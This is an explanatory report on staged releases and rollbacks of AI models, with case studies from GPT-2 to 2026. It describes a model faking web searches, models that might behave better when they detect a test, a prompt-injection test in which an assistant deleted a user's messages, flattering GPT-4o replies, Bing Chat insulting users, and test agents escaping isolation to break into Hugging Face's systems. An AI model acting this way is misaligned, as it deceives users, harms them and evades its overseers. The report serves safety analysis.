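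Williams and colleagues' largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real service. Even at the predicted rate, a developer would need only about 176,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a case, so a replay can reveal a problem even when it badly underestimates how common the problem is.

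Reviewers may need to see more than one case to recognise a new kind of problem. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to detect. With about 700,000 replies, the rarest problem they could count on finding had a rate of 1 in 35,000, which gives 20 expected cases. A problem with rate p therefore needs about 20/p uses instead of 3/p.

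Detecting rarer failures requires other methods. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate.

Replays are also harder for models to recognise than conventional tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests in every category. It labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore be less likely to change its behaviour in a replay.

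Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

An imitated tool can hide problems in the real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system for testing customer-service agents that runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The system caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but it used imitations of tools that could change customers' records, so it couldn't test the real tools' side effects. Even if all 100 conversations pass, that rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Connecting the test to live systems is more realistic but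 can cause real harm. For software in general, *FIRE* (2026) recommends isolating some of the connected systems, monitoring others and limiting how many machines replayed traffic can reach.

Old conversations also can't show how users will behave when a model gains new abilities or permissions. If Heron's developer lets it send email for the first time, no earlier conversation will include a user who asked it to email 5,000 strangers. The developer still needs a small release for a step like this.

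### When the arithmetic fails

These estimates assume that early use resembles later use. At LinkedIn, results from an experiment's first day mostly reflect heavy users, because people who visit once a week have not yet appeared. Suppose Heron gives harmful medical advice in 1 of 1,000 conversations in Welsh, and 1% of its conversations will eventually be in Welsh. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but if the first users include no Welsh speakers, the trial can run for years without revealing the problem. If the developer recruits Welsh speakers, about 3,000 of their conversations would be enough to reveal it. A deliberately varied group of early users can therefore reveal more than a much larger group of volunteers.

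Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might turn up only once in 10 million ordinary prompts, so 1,000 ordinary users would take years to find it. An attacker who learns from each refusal might find it in an afternoon and post it online, and thousands of people could then use it the same day. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't cover attackers who adapt. A trial that reveals no misuse is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe from it, and can't replace specialist testing before release.

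When harms take time to appear, like those of the tutoring system, recent uses don't yet count towards n. A 30-day delay turns Heron's 15-day trial into a 45-day wait. If total use doubles every week, only about 5% of it is more than 30 days old, so a service that has had 10 million conversations has only about 500,000 old enough for the harm to have appeared.

Agents that work together may fail together. Suppose 300 agents share instructions and a memory, and one bad entry in that memory makes all of them fail. If 1,000 such teams complete one task per agent, the developer records 300,000 tasks but has only 1,000 independent trials. If each team has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the developer has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem, rather than the 95% chance that 300,000 independent trials would give. The developer should therefore count independent teams when it calculates n.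 Because one failure affects all 300 agents at once, it should also limit how many agents can share a memory or send each other instructions.

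## What past phased releases caught and missed

There are three likely reasons a phased release lets a problem through. People may have seen the problem at an early stage and gone ahead anyway, the early users or measurements may have been unable to reveal it, or the early group may have been too small. A larger early group helps only if the problem was too rare to show up in a smaller one. In each of the seven releases below, from 2019 to 2026, the developer chose the stages itself.

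### More parameters or more users

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It withheld the full version at first because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and disinformation, and released the model in four sizes over the year. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), published that August, lists versions with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November. Each version was two to three times as large as the one before, and the releases were about three months apart.

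OpenAI's plan allowed it to withhold the last release. In August, it said that findings from a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its decision. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

That result is hard to interpret. Anyone could download the smaller models, so OpenAI couldn't count their uses, and a spammer had no reason to report back. Others were also building similar models. In August, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI said it had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2 since February. By November, other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The final step probably added little danger, because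 a capable group could already get something similar elsewhere.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on its own servers and enlarged the audience instead. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that the first group was 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, and dates the preview to March 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), written on 18 May, dates it to April. By then, users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI started to admit up to 1,000 people a week.

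In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it would open DALL-E 2 to a million people from its waiting list (Tech Brew, 2022). It removed the list on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022).

If OpenAI kept to 1,000 people a week, it admitted about 9,000 in the nine weeks between the May and July announcements. The million places announced in July were roughly a hundred times that number. OpenAI also widened permissions in the same announcement by letting users sell their images.

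The early stages helped OpenAI improve its filters. It had adjusted them by May, and in September OpenAI (2022) said they had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and that it had built new ways to detect misuse. PulseAugur's *OpenAI expands DALL-E 2 access, refining safety systems with user feedback*, an automated summary of the May post, puts the share of shared images flagged for breaking the rules at under 0.05%. Even if users had shared all 3 million images, that would be fewer than 1,500, few enough for staff to look at each one. A few thousand users were enough to expose attempts to get around the filters, because these were fairly common and OpenAI could see them on its own servers. But the first 200 users were people OpenAI trusted, who were less likely than the public to make such attempts.

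### Bing Chat's early complaints

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group in early February 2023. Within days it was insulting some users, and Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a disturbing conversation in which it called itself Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

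Users had discovered these failures months earlier. During a 2022 test in India, the chatbot told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to Microsoft forum posts reported by Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without such complaints, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some. The early group was large enough for the failures to appear, but nobody with the power to act on them noticed.

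Microsoft could have discounted the complaints if the Indian test had used a much weaker model. In 2024 it told The New York Times that the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model (report carried by the NZ Herald). After a 2026 New Yorker investigation, it confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he was told that Microsoft had started the test without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. He also said that the board learned of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft disputed his account in 2024.

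A second warning came from OpenAI, which told Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

Microsoft opened its 2023 preview of the new Bing to selected people in more than 169 countries. In the first week, 71% of users gave the AI answers a thumbs up, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft also found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. The approval rating could be high despite this problem because few people chatted for that long. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

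On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. A few days later, it raised the limits to 6 and 60. The session limit reached 10 in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and 20 by the end of that month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). On 1 June, the limits rose to 30 per session and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). The session limit also stopped briefly at 8 and 15, so Microsoft never raised it by more than half at once.

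These steps were unusually small, and they applied to session length, which had caused the trouble. If Microsoft had removed 99% of users and left sessions unlimited, the remaining 1% would have had the same strange conversations. It is less clear how much the small steps contributed to safety, because Microsoft was releasing improvements to Bing every day. The chatbot that handled 20 turns in late March may have been quite different from the one that struggled with 15 in February.

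### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it passed a small user test, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

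Tests on prepared questions looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive user results.

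The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
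- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users were back on the earlier version, and OpenAI expected to finish with paying users that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

A larger A/B test would not have helped much, because OpenAI was counting the fault as a benefit. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, a test with 10,000 people would show this, and a test with 10 million would only show it more precisely. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if the numbers look good, and to add tests for flattery. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback, which should be more informative than a thumbs up.

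An intermediate stage might have helped, though. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to all of them in about a day. A release to 1% would have reached about 5 million people a week. If OpenAI had held the update at that stage over the weekend, it would probably have received much the same complaints.

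Some harms may have been too rare for any small test to detect. The New York Times later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, according to The Decoder. These cases can't simply be blamed on the April update, because Sam Altman was already receiving emails about worrying conversations by March.

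Fifty cases among 500 million users would be one in 10 million, but reporters can find only some cases. Suppose the true rate was 100 times higher, or one in 100,000 users. A test would then need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and OpenAI would still have to distinguish it from the crises people have without a chatbot. Among these seven releases, this is the most plausible example of a harm that a small stage could not have revealed.

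### A pilot of a browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan use Claude inside the Chrome browser, where it could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model obeys them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read a fake security email containing instructions to delete the user's messages, and it deleted them without asking for confirmation.

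Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks worked 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the defences reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. These figures all come from internal tests before the pilot, so they are not evidence of what its 1,000 users found.

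Anthropic therefore began the pilot knowing that about one in nine of its test attacks still worked. To limit the possible damage, it blocked Claude from financial sites and had it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, though users could choose an autonomous mode with fewer checks. Anthropic also looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical. This was a sensible way to handle a known weakness, because it limited both exposure and permissions.

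Three months later, on 24 November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and on 18 December to the other paid plans. For the November stage, it measured how often attacks succeeded using an adaptive program that tried and combined techniques known to work. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the older Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards would have allowed 7.6%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the newer model. The August figures came from a different test, so the 11.2% reported then can't be validly compared with the 1.4%.

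Anthropic wanted the pilot to show how people browse and which attacks they encounter, and said it had learned from months of real use. But 1,000 careful users may encounter very few attacks. If each user gave Claude 10 tasks a day for 91 days, one task in 100,000 encountered an attack, and 11.2% of attacks worked, the whole pilot would include about one successful attack, and its victim might not notice. The pilot was probably more useful for learning which sites and tasks people cared about, while paid attackers provided most of the evidence about security.

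The later expansion also increased permissions. Claude can now visit financial sites if the user agrees, and by default it screens its own actions in the side panel and carries out those it judges lower-risk. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the attack success rate in internal tests is now below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8, though the risk is "not zero". Total harm can rise even when the success rate falls. If the rate falls a hundredfold while use grows a thousandfold, there will be ten times as many successful attacks, and each may be able to do more harm.

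### Organisations before the public

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, because it was concerned that the model could make large cyberattacks more likely and wanted to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic, the first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, about eight weeks after the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 initial partners, making the group about four times as large.

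By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software. This is strong evidence that the model was useful to them, and also a reason to keep it from attackers. But Anthropic had chosen partners with good reasons to behave well, so their results are not evidence of what criminals would do with the model. Eight more weeks with the same kind of partner would not have provided that evidence.

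A head start also needs a different calculation from a trial, because it should last until the defenders have repaired enough flaws, however quickly they find them. For example, if partners find 10,000 flaws in eight weeks but repair only 1,000 a week, 2,000 are still open, and the next stage should wait at least two more weeks.

Anthropic did not open later Mythos models to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists earlier announcements that Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable, and then returned for some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. The government therefore seems to have caused the interruption, not a fault that the partners found. Mythos 5.1 also remained limited to vetted organisations.

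OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access program and said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first group included some cybersecurity customers. A few days of use could reveal common faults, such as broken tools or needless refusals, but not harms that develop slowly, and the short gap gave defenders little head start.

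OpenAI had also announced the next stage before the first had produced any results. With GPT-2, it had said publicly what might change its plans. A company that has promised a model to paying customers will find it harder to withhold it. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that OpenAI said it had strengthened Astra's safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, so the company may have been relying mainly on its work before the release.

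### Comparing the seven releases

"Unknown" in the table means that there is no clear public evidence either way, not that the release had no problems.

| Release | Stages | Time between stages | Found during early stages | Found later | Could the early stage show the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B parameters | About 3 months | No strong evidence of misuse | Unknown | Misuse of downloaded models was hard to see at any size |
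| DALL-E 2 (2022) | 200 users; up to 1,000 more a week; 1 million invited; open sign-up | About 1, 2 and 2 months | Weaknesses in filters | Unknown | Yes, and OpenAI acted on it |
| Bing Chat (2022–23) | Test in India; limited preview; sessions of 5 turns, rising to 30 | Days to 2 months between session limits | Hostile replies in India | The same behaviour in the preview | Yes, but Microsoft missed it |
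| GPT-4o update (2025) | Small A/B test; all users | Full release took about a day | Some testers felt it was off | Excessive flattery, within 3 days | Partly, but OpenAI gave more weight to user ratings |
| Claude for Chrome (2025) | 1,000 users; all Max subscribers; all paid plans | 3 months; 24 days | Prompt injection, in tests before the pilot | Unknown | Yes in internal tests, but users may have met few attacks |
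| Mythos Preview (2026) | About 50 organisations; about 200 | 8 weeks | Over 10,000 serious flaws in software | Unknown | Vetted partners could not reveal criminal misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Limited set of organisations; paying users and developers | Days | Unknown | Unknown | The stage was too short for slow harms |

Only Bing Chat and the GPT-4o update clearly failed in public, and in both cases somebody had noticed warning signs before the wider release. Microsoft needed a way for complaints to reach the people in charge, and OpenAI needed a rule that let its testers' doubts delay a launch. Neither company's main mistake was choosing too small a group for the early stage. But the record is biased towards this conclusion, because a problem too rare to show up in the early stage may also be too rare for anyone to have traced it to the release since.

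### What a fair test would need

Seven releases from three companies are too few to compare one step size with another, and they differ in almost everything else. There is no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once or held the GPT-4o update at 1%. OpenAI also described its A/B test only as small and Astra's first group only as limited. Without the number of users and how long they used the model, outsiders can't calculate whether a problem should have appeared.

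Successes are also harder to find than failures. A developer that notices a fault when a release has reached 1% of users and fixes it that afternoon has little reason to publicize it, whereas news outlets widely reported the failures of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which know the most about their releases but have an interest in making them look good.

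A fair test would assign updates at random to different schedules. For example, half could go from 1% of users to everyone after six days, while the other half went from 1% to 10% after three days and to everyone after six. Both groups would reach everyone at the same time, so a difference in results would come from the size of the steps and not from extra time. Staff would have to monitor both groups equally well and decide in advance what counts as a serious problem. The developer would compare how many people each problem affected and publish every result, including the problems it caught early.

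Serious problems are rare, so an experiment comparing large and small release steps would need many updates. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious problem, and the developer misses half of these problems before general release with large steps but only a fifth with small steps. Then 5% of updates in the large-step group and 2% in the small-step group would reach everyone with a serious problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 585 updates in each group. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and at that rate the experiment would take 234 years.

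A developer could get an answer sooner by planting harmless faults. An outside evaluator might make a chatbot occasionally give the wrong date for a minor historical event, without telling the staff who look for problems. Each fault could have its own switch and randomly chosen schedule. If staff missed half of the faults under one schedule and a fifth under the other, about 36 faults per schedule would be enough to detect the difference, and the developer could test many of them within a single update. Users should know that the company runs these experiments, and the evaluator should be able to switch off any fault immediately.

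This would measure how well different steps reveal ordinary, visible mistakes. It would be much less informative about flattery that users enjoy or about deliberate misuse.

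## Rollback: how much harm happens before a release is withdrawn

When a problem gets past the early stages, the damage depends partly on how fast the developer can withdraw the model. Google engineers plan for this with every software release. They assume each new version may contain bugs, some of which will appear only in real use (Hilton 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*).

### Ways to withdraw a hosted model

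The simplest way to prepare for a rollback is to keep the earlier version running. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes blue/green deployment, in which a company runs two copies of its service, one handling users' requests and the other loaded with the new version. The company releases the new version by redirecting traffic at the router, and withdraws it by reversing the change. This takes twice the computing resources, which for a frontier model means a second set of expensive chips.

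A phased release needs less spare capacity at first. While Heron's new version serves 10% of users, the old version still serves the other 90%, so it needs only a ninth more capacity to serve everyone again. Once the new version serves everyone, the developer will be tempted to use the old version's chips for something else. If it does, a rollback has to wait until staff free enough chips and load the old weights. The developer should keep the old version ready at least until it expects even the slowest serious harm to have appeared.

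Running both versions also lets the developer compare them. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the failure rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point, which may look like noise. Google therefore recommends measuring each version separately. Software can then pause or reverse the release automatically when the new version does much worse than the old one.

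A developer doesn't always have to withdraw the whole model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of response:

- restricting users, by blocking suspected attackers or admitting only an approved list;
- limiting how often people or programs can use the model;
- removing or weakening features, such as fine-tuning, long conversations or acting without approval;
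- restricting uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or disconnecting the web browser;
- shutting the model down.

In one fictional case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. Agents built on the model can now run long enough to be useful, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It can leave the model in place because the higher limit caused the trouble.

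In another case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a second company's filters. That company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

A model is easiest to withdraw soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Withdrawing a model that runs part of a hospital or a power company could do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree in advance with such customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should also allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency.

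### Who decides, and how quickly

Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, divides an outage into the time it takes to detect the problem and the time it takes to repair it. If a company's logs take five minutes to process, every alarm based on them comes five minutes late, which adds to the detection time. The repair is complete when users are no longer affected, even if engineers still don't know the cause. Going back to an old version therefore counts as a repair, and it is usually much faster than fixing the new one.

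This matters more for AI, because finding the cause of a problem can take weeks. A guidebook from In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, advises every organisation to write a short-term containment plan before it deploys an AI system. The plan describes what to do with the system during the investigation.

Somebody who hears about the problem also needs the authority to act, as the missed complaints about Bing Chat showed. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. They suggest automatic responses for failures that move too fast for people to react, and human judgement for failures that nobody anticipated. The plan should also name who decides if the usual person is unavailable.

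Investigators may sometimes want to wait before intervening, because an attacker who doesn't know he has been detected may reveal who he is and what he wants. This can be worthwhile, but the harm continues each day they wait. Reporting an incident to the authorities doesn't stop the harm either. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against confusing incident reporting with incident response.

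### How much harm happens first

Suppose that each user experiences r harmful events a day on average, and that E people use the model. The developer notices each event with probability q, and decides there is a problem after noticing k of them. On average, this takes

k/q

events, whatever the size of the release, and k/(qrE) days.

Harm continues after that point. Let D be the delay in days before an event's effects become visible, and T the time the developer takes to respond. Events that have not yet come to light accumulate during D, and more happen during T. The expected total is therefore

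k/q + rE(D + T).

For example, suppose Heron causes one harmful event per 10,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using it for one day. The developer notices one event in five and needs three noticed events to raise the alarm, so k/q is 15. Delay and response together take four days.

| Users | Time for 15 events to happen | Events in the next four days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
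| 12,500 | 12 days | 5 | 20 |
| 250,000 | 14 hours | 100 | 115 |
| 5,000,000 | 43 minutes | 2,000 | 2,015 |

Google uses a simpler model, where harm is proportional to the share of traffic that receives the faulty version. That model assumes detection takes about as long for a small release as for a large one, which is reasonable when 20% of requests fail immediately. When failures are rare, detection takes longer in a small release, so the model underestimates the harm. In the table, reducing the release from 250,000 users to 12,500 cuts exposure by 95% but harm by only 83%, because about 15 events still have to happen before the alarm goes off.

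The best way to reduce harm therefore depends on the size of the release. With 12,500 users, noticing 80% of events instead of 20% would cut the total from 20 events to about 9, while halving the four-day delay would cut it only to 17.5. With 250,000 users, the same improvement in monitoring would cut the total from 115 to 104, while halving the delay would cut it to 65. A developer should improve its monitoring before the first small stages and its ability to respond quickly before the large ones.

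### From a tolerated loss to a number of users

If the developer can tolerate L events during the delay and response, it can calculate the largest acceptable release:

E = L / (r(D + T)).

If one event occurs per 10,000 user-days, delay and response take four days in total, and the developer tolerates 100 events, the limit is 100 / (0.0001 × 4), or 250,000 users. If L also has to cover the events before the alarm, the developer should subtract k/q from L before calculating the limit.

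If harm is visible immediately, all four days are response time, and cutting them to two doubles the limit to 500,000 users. The gain is smaller when most of the delay is spent waiting for harm to appear. If harm takes three days to appear and the response takes one, halving the response time raises the limit only to about 286,000.

The developer can also cut exposure before it finishes investigating. Suppose effects show after one day and the full response takes three more, but six hours after the alarm the developer returns 90% of users to the old version. The expected harm at 250,000 users falls from 100 events to about 38, so the developer could start with about 656,000 users and still expect 100. It should at least stop admitting new users. If the number of users doubled during those four days without a partial rollback, the expected harm would be about 144 events rather than 100.

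The limit controls only the average number of events, so a release expected to cause 100 will cause more than 100 almost half the time. The method from Li and colleagues instead limits the chance of going over budget. To keep that chance to about 5% here, the developer would plan for about 85 events, or roughly 210,000 users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) also chooses the next stage based on how much risk is tolerated. Its algorithm can raise the share of users or return it to zero, but it can't make a partial cut like the one above.

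A developer also has to estimate r before it knows what will go wrong. If it notices only one in five events, then by the rule of three it needs 150,000 user-days without noticing any to rule out rates above one in 10,000 per user-day. That trial would justify a release to 250,000 people, but only with respect to harms the trial could have revealed.

### When one event is too many

The formula works for harms that are small, similar and frequent enough to count. It fails when a single event is catastrophic, because the alarm goes off only after at least one event has happened. If the developer could tolerate only a one-in-1,000 chance of such an event, the formula would limit Heron to 2.5 users, and even that limit doesn't count the event that sets off the alarm.

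The developer has to act before these harms occur. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that starts to explain how to design a new pathogen, where an automatic filter has to block the text before anyone reads it. Similarly, one of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangerous abilities to prepare for is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

Misuse can also raise r suddenly. If someone posts a way around Heron's safeguards and harmful events become 100 times as common, 250,000 users will produce 10,000 events in four days instead of 100. The developer would have had to stop at 2,500 users to stay within its original tolerance. It probably wouldn't accept such a small release, so it needs another way to limit the damage, such as switching off the affected feature within minutes.

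### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, the update had affected 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's count (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

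The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Staff had to apply the fix to each machine by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. A developer that counted only the 78 minutes before the reversal would badly underestimate the harm, because many customers were still recovering days later.

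CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its main program. Its own staff used them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update contained data for spotting new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike didn't stage such updates. It had relied on a stress test in March, the success of four earlier updates of the same type, and an automatic checker, which had a bug and passed the bad data.

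CrowdStrike would probably have caught this fault in a small first stage, because crashing computers are easy to notice. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the machines the update eventually reached, the fault would have affected at most 85,000 machines in those 78 minutes. The company has since promised to release updates of this type gradually, starting with a small group, and to test whether it can reverse them.

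Delaying the update by an hour for most customers would have done little harm compared with this outage, even though security updates are urgent and a slow release leaves some customers unprotected. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing new models in stages but changing system prompts, filters or tool settings for everyone at once.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than software on millions of computers, but some of its effects remain after the developer switches it off:

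- **Published or stolen weights.** Whoever has a copy can keep running it. O'Brien and colleagues limit their advice to models whose developers control access, because restrictions on downloaded models are largely unenforceable.
- **Leaked data.** A company can change a leaked password, but it can't make a stranger forget someone's medical history. Google notes that its simple model of harm doesn't cover data leaks.
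- **Actions by agents.** Emails, payments and changes to other people's systems remain after the agent stops.
- **Distilled models.** Blocking a customer prevents it from collecting more answers to train a copy, but it keeps the answers it has and any model already trained on them.
- **Users' attachment.** People may build their work around a particular version or become fond of its manner. Returning them to another version can upset them even if it is safer.

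Developers also become less willing to withdraw a model as users grow attached to it and customers come to depend on it, so a rollback that was easy in the first week may still be technically possible a year later but would hurt the developer's business.

The developer can make some of these effects reversible in advance by having an agent move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, hold emails for ten minutes before sending them, and prepare payments for a person to approve. If nine in ten of Heron's harmful events were deletions of files that customers could easily restore, the rate of permanent harm would fall to a tenth. With the same tolerance for permanent harm, the developer could release Heron to 2.5 million people instead of 250,000.

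Usage limits can also slow copying. If training a useful copy takes a million answers, someone with one account limited to 1,000 a day would need almost three years to collect them. With 100 accounts, they would need only ten days, so the developer would also have to detect coordinated accounts.

### More evidence before an irreversible step

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer end the harm by withdrawing the model, so T becomes the whole time people keep using it. Suppose 250,000 people use Heron's published weights for three years. If the developer still tolerates only 100 harmful events, the rate can be at most about one per 2.7 million user-days, compared with one per 10,000 for the hosted release, which it could withdraw within four days.

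By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 41 million user-days without a noticed event, instead of 150,000. A trial with 1,000 people would take more than a century to reach that total, while a hosted release with 250,000 users would take about five and a half months. The developer could therefore offer Heron as a hosted service first and consider publishing the weights later.

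Even a clean record from that service would not cover all the risks of publishing the weights, because people who download them can train away the safeguards and use the model in ways the hosted service blocked. The developer would therefore need specialists to test modified versions before publication, including some with the safeguards removed.

The developer needs the same evidence in case the weights are stolen, and it cannot choose when that happens. Each new data centre or partner that receives a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care when partners have the weights. A developer that has tested Heron only as a hosted model should therefore treat sending the weights to a partner as a separate step, even if the partner's customers will see the same service.

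## Training runs and internal use before public release

Before it reaches its first customer, Heron's successor may make millions of attempts at practice tasks, attack simulated networks in safety tests and write part of the code for the model after it. Any of these can be a larger step than the public release.

Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, Heron's successor trains on batches of 500 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each task and gets through 200 batches a day. That is 1.6 million attempts a day, or 160 times the use in Plan A, the release to 20 companies. If one attempt in 100,000 does something harmful outside its task, the run produces 16 such events a day. Training can also make these events more common, because a model that scores well by breaking a rule will tend to break it again. A failure rate measured during the run may therefore be out of date within days.

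These attempts do little harm if the model can only write text that nobody reads, so the size of the step depends mostly on the model's tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company considered frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments its highest-risk work. Both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

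Formal risk processes often start after training and internal use have begun. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under Californian and European law, applies its assessments to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### A test with 1,200 agents

The Hugging Face incident began as a safety test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. From 8 July 2026, agents in the test got out of their isolated environments and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, also took part.

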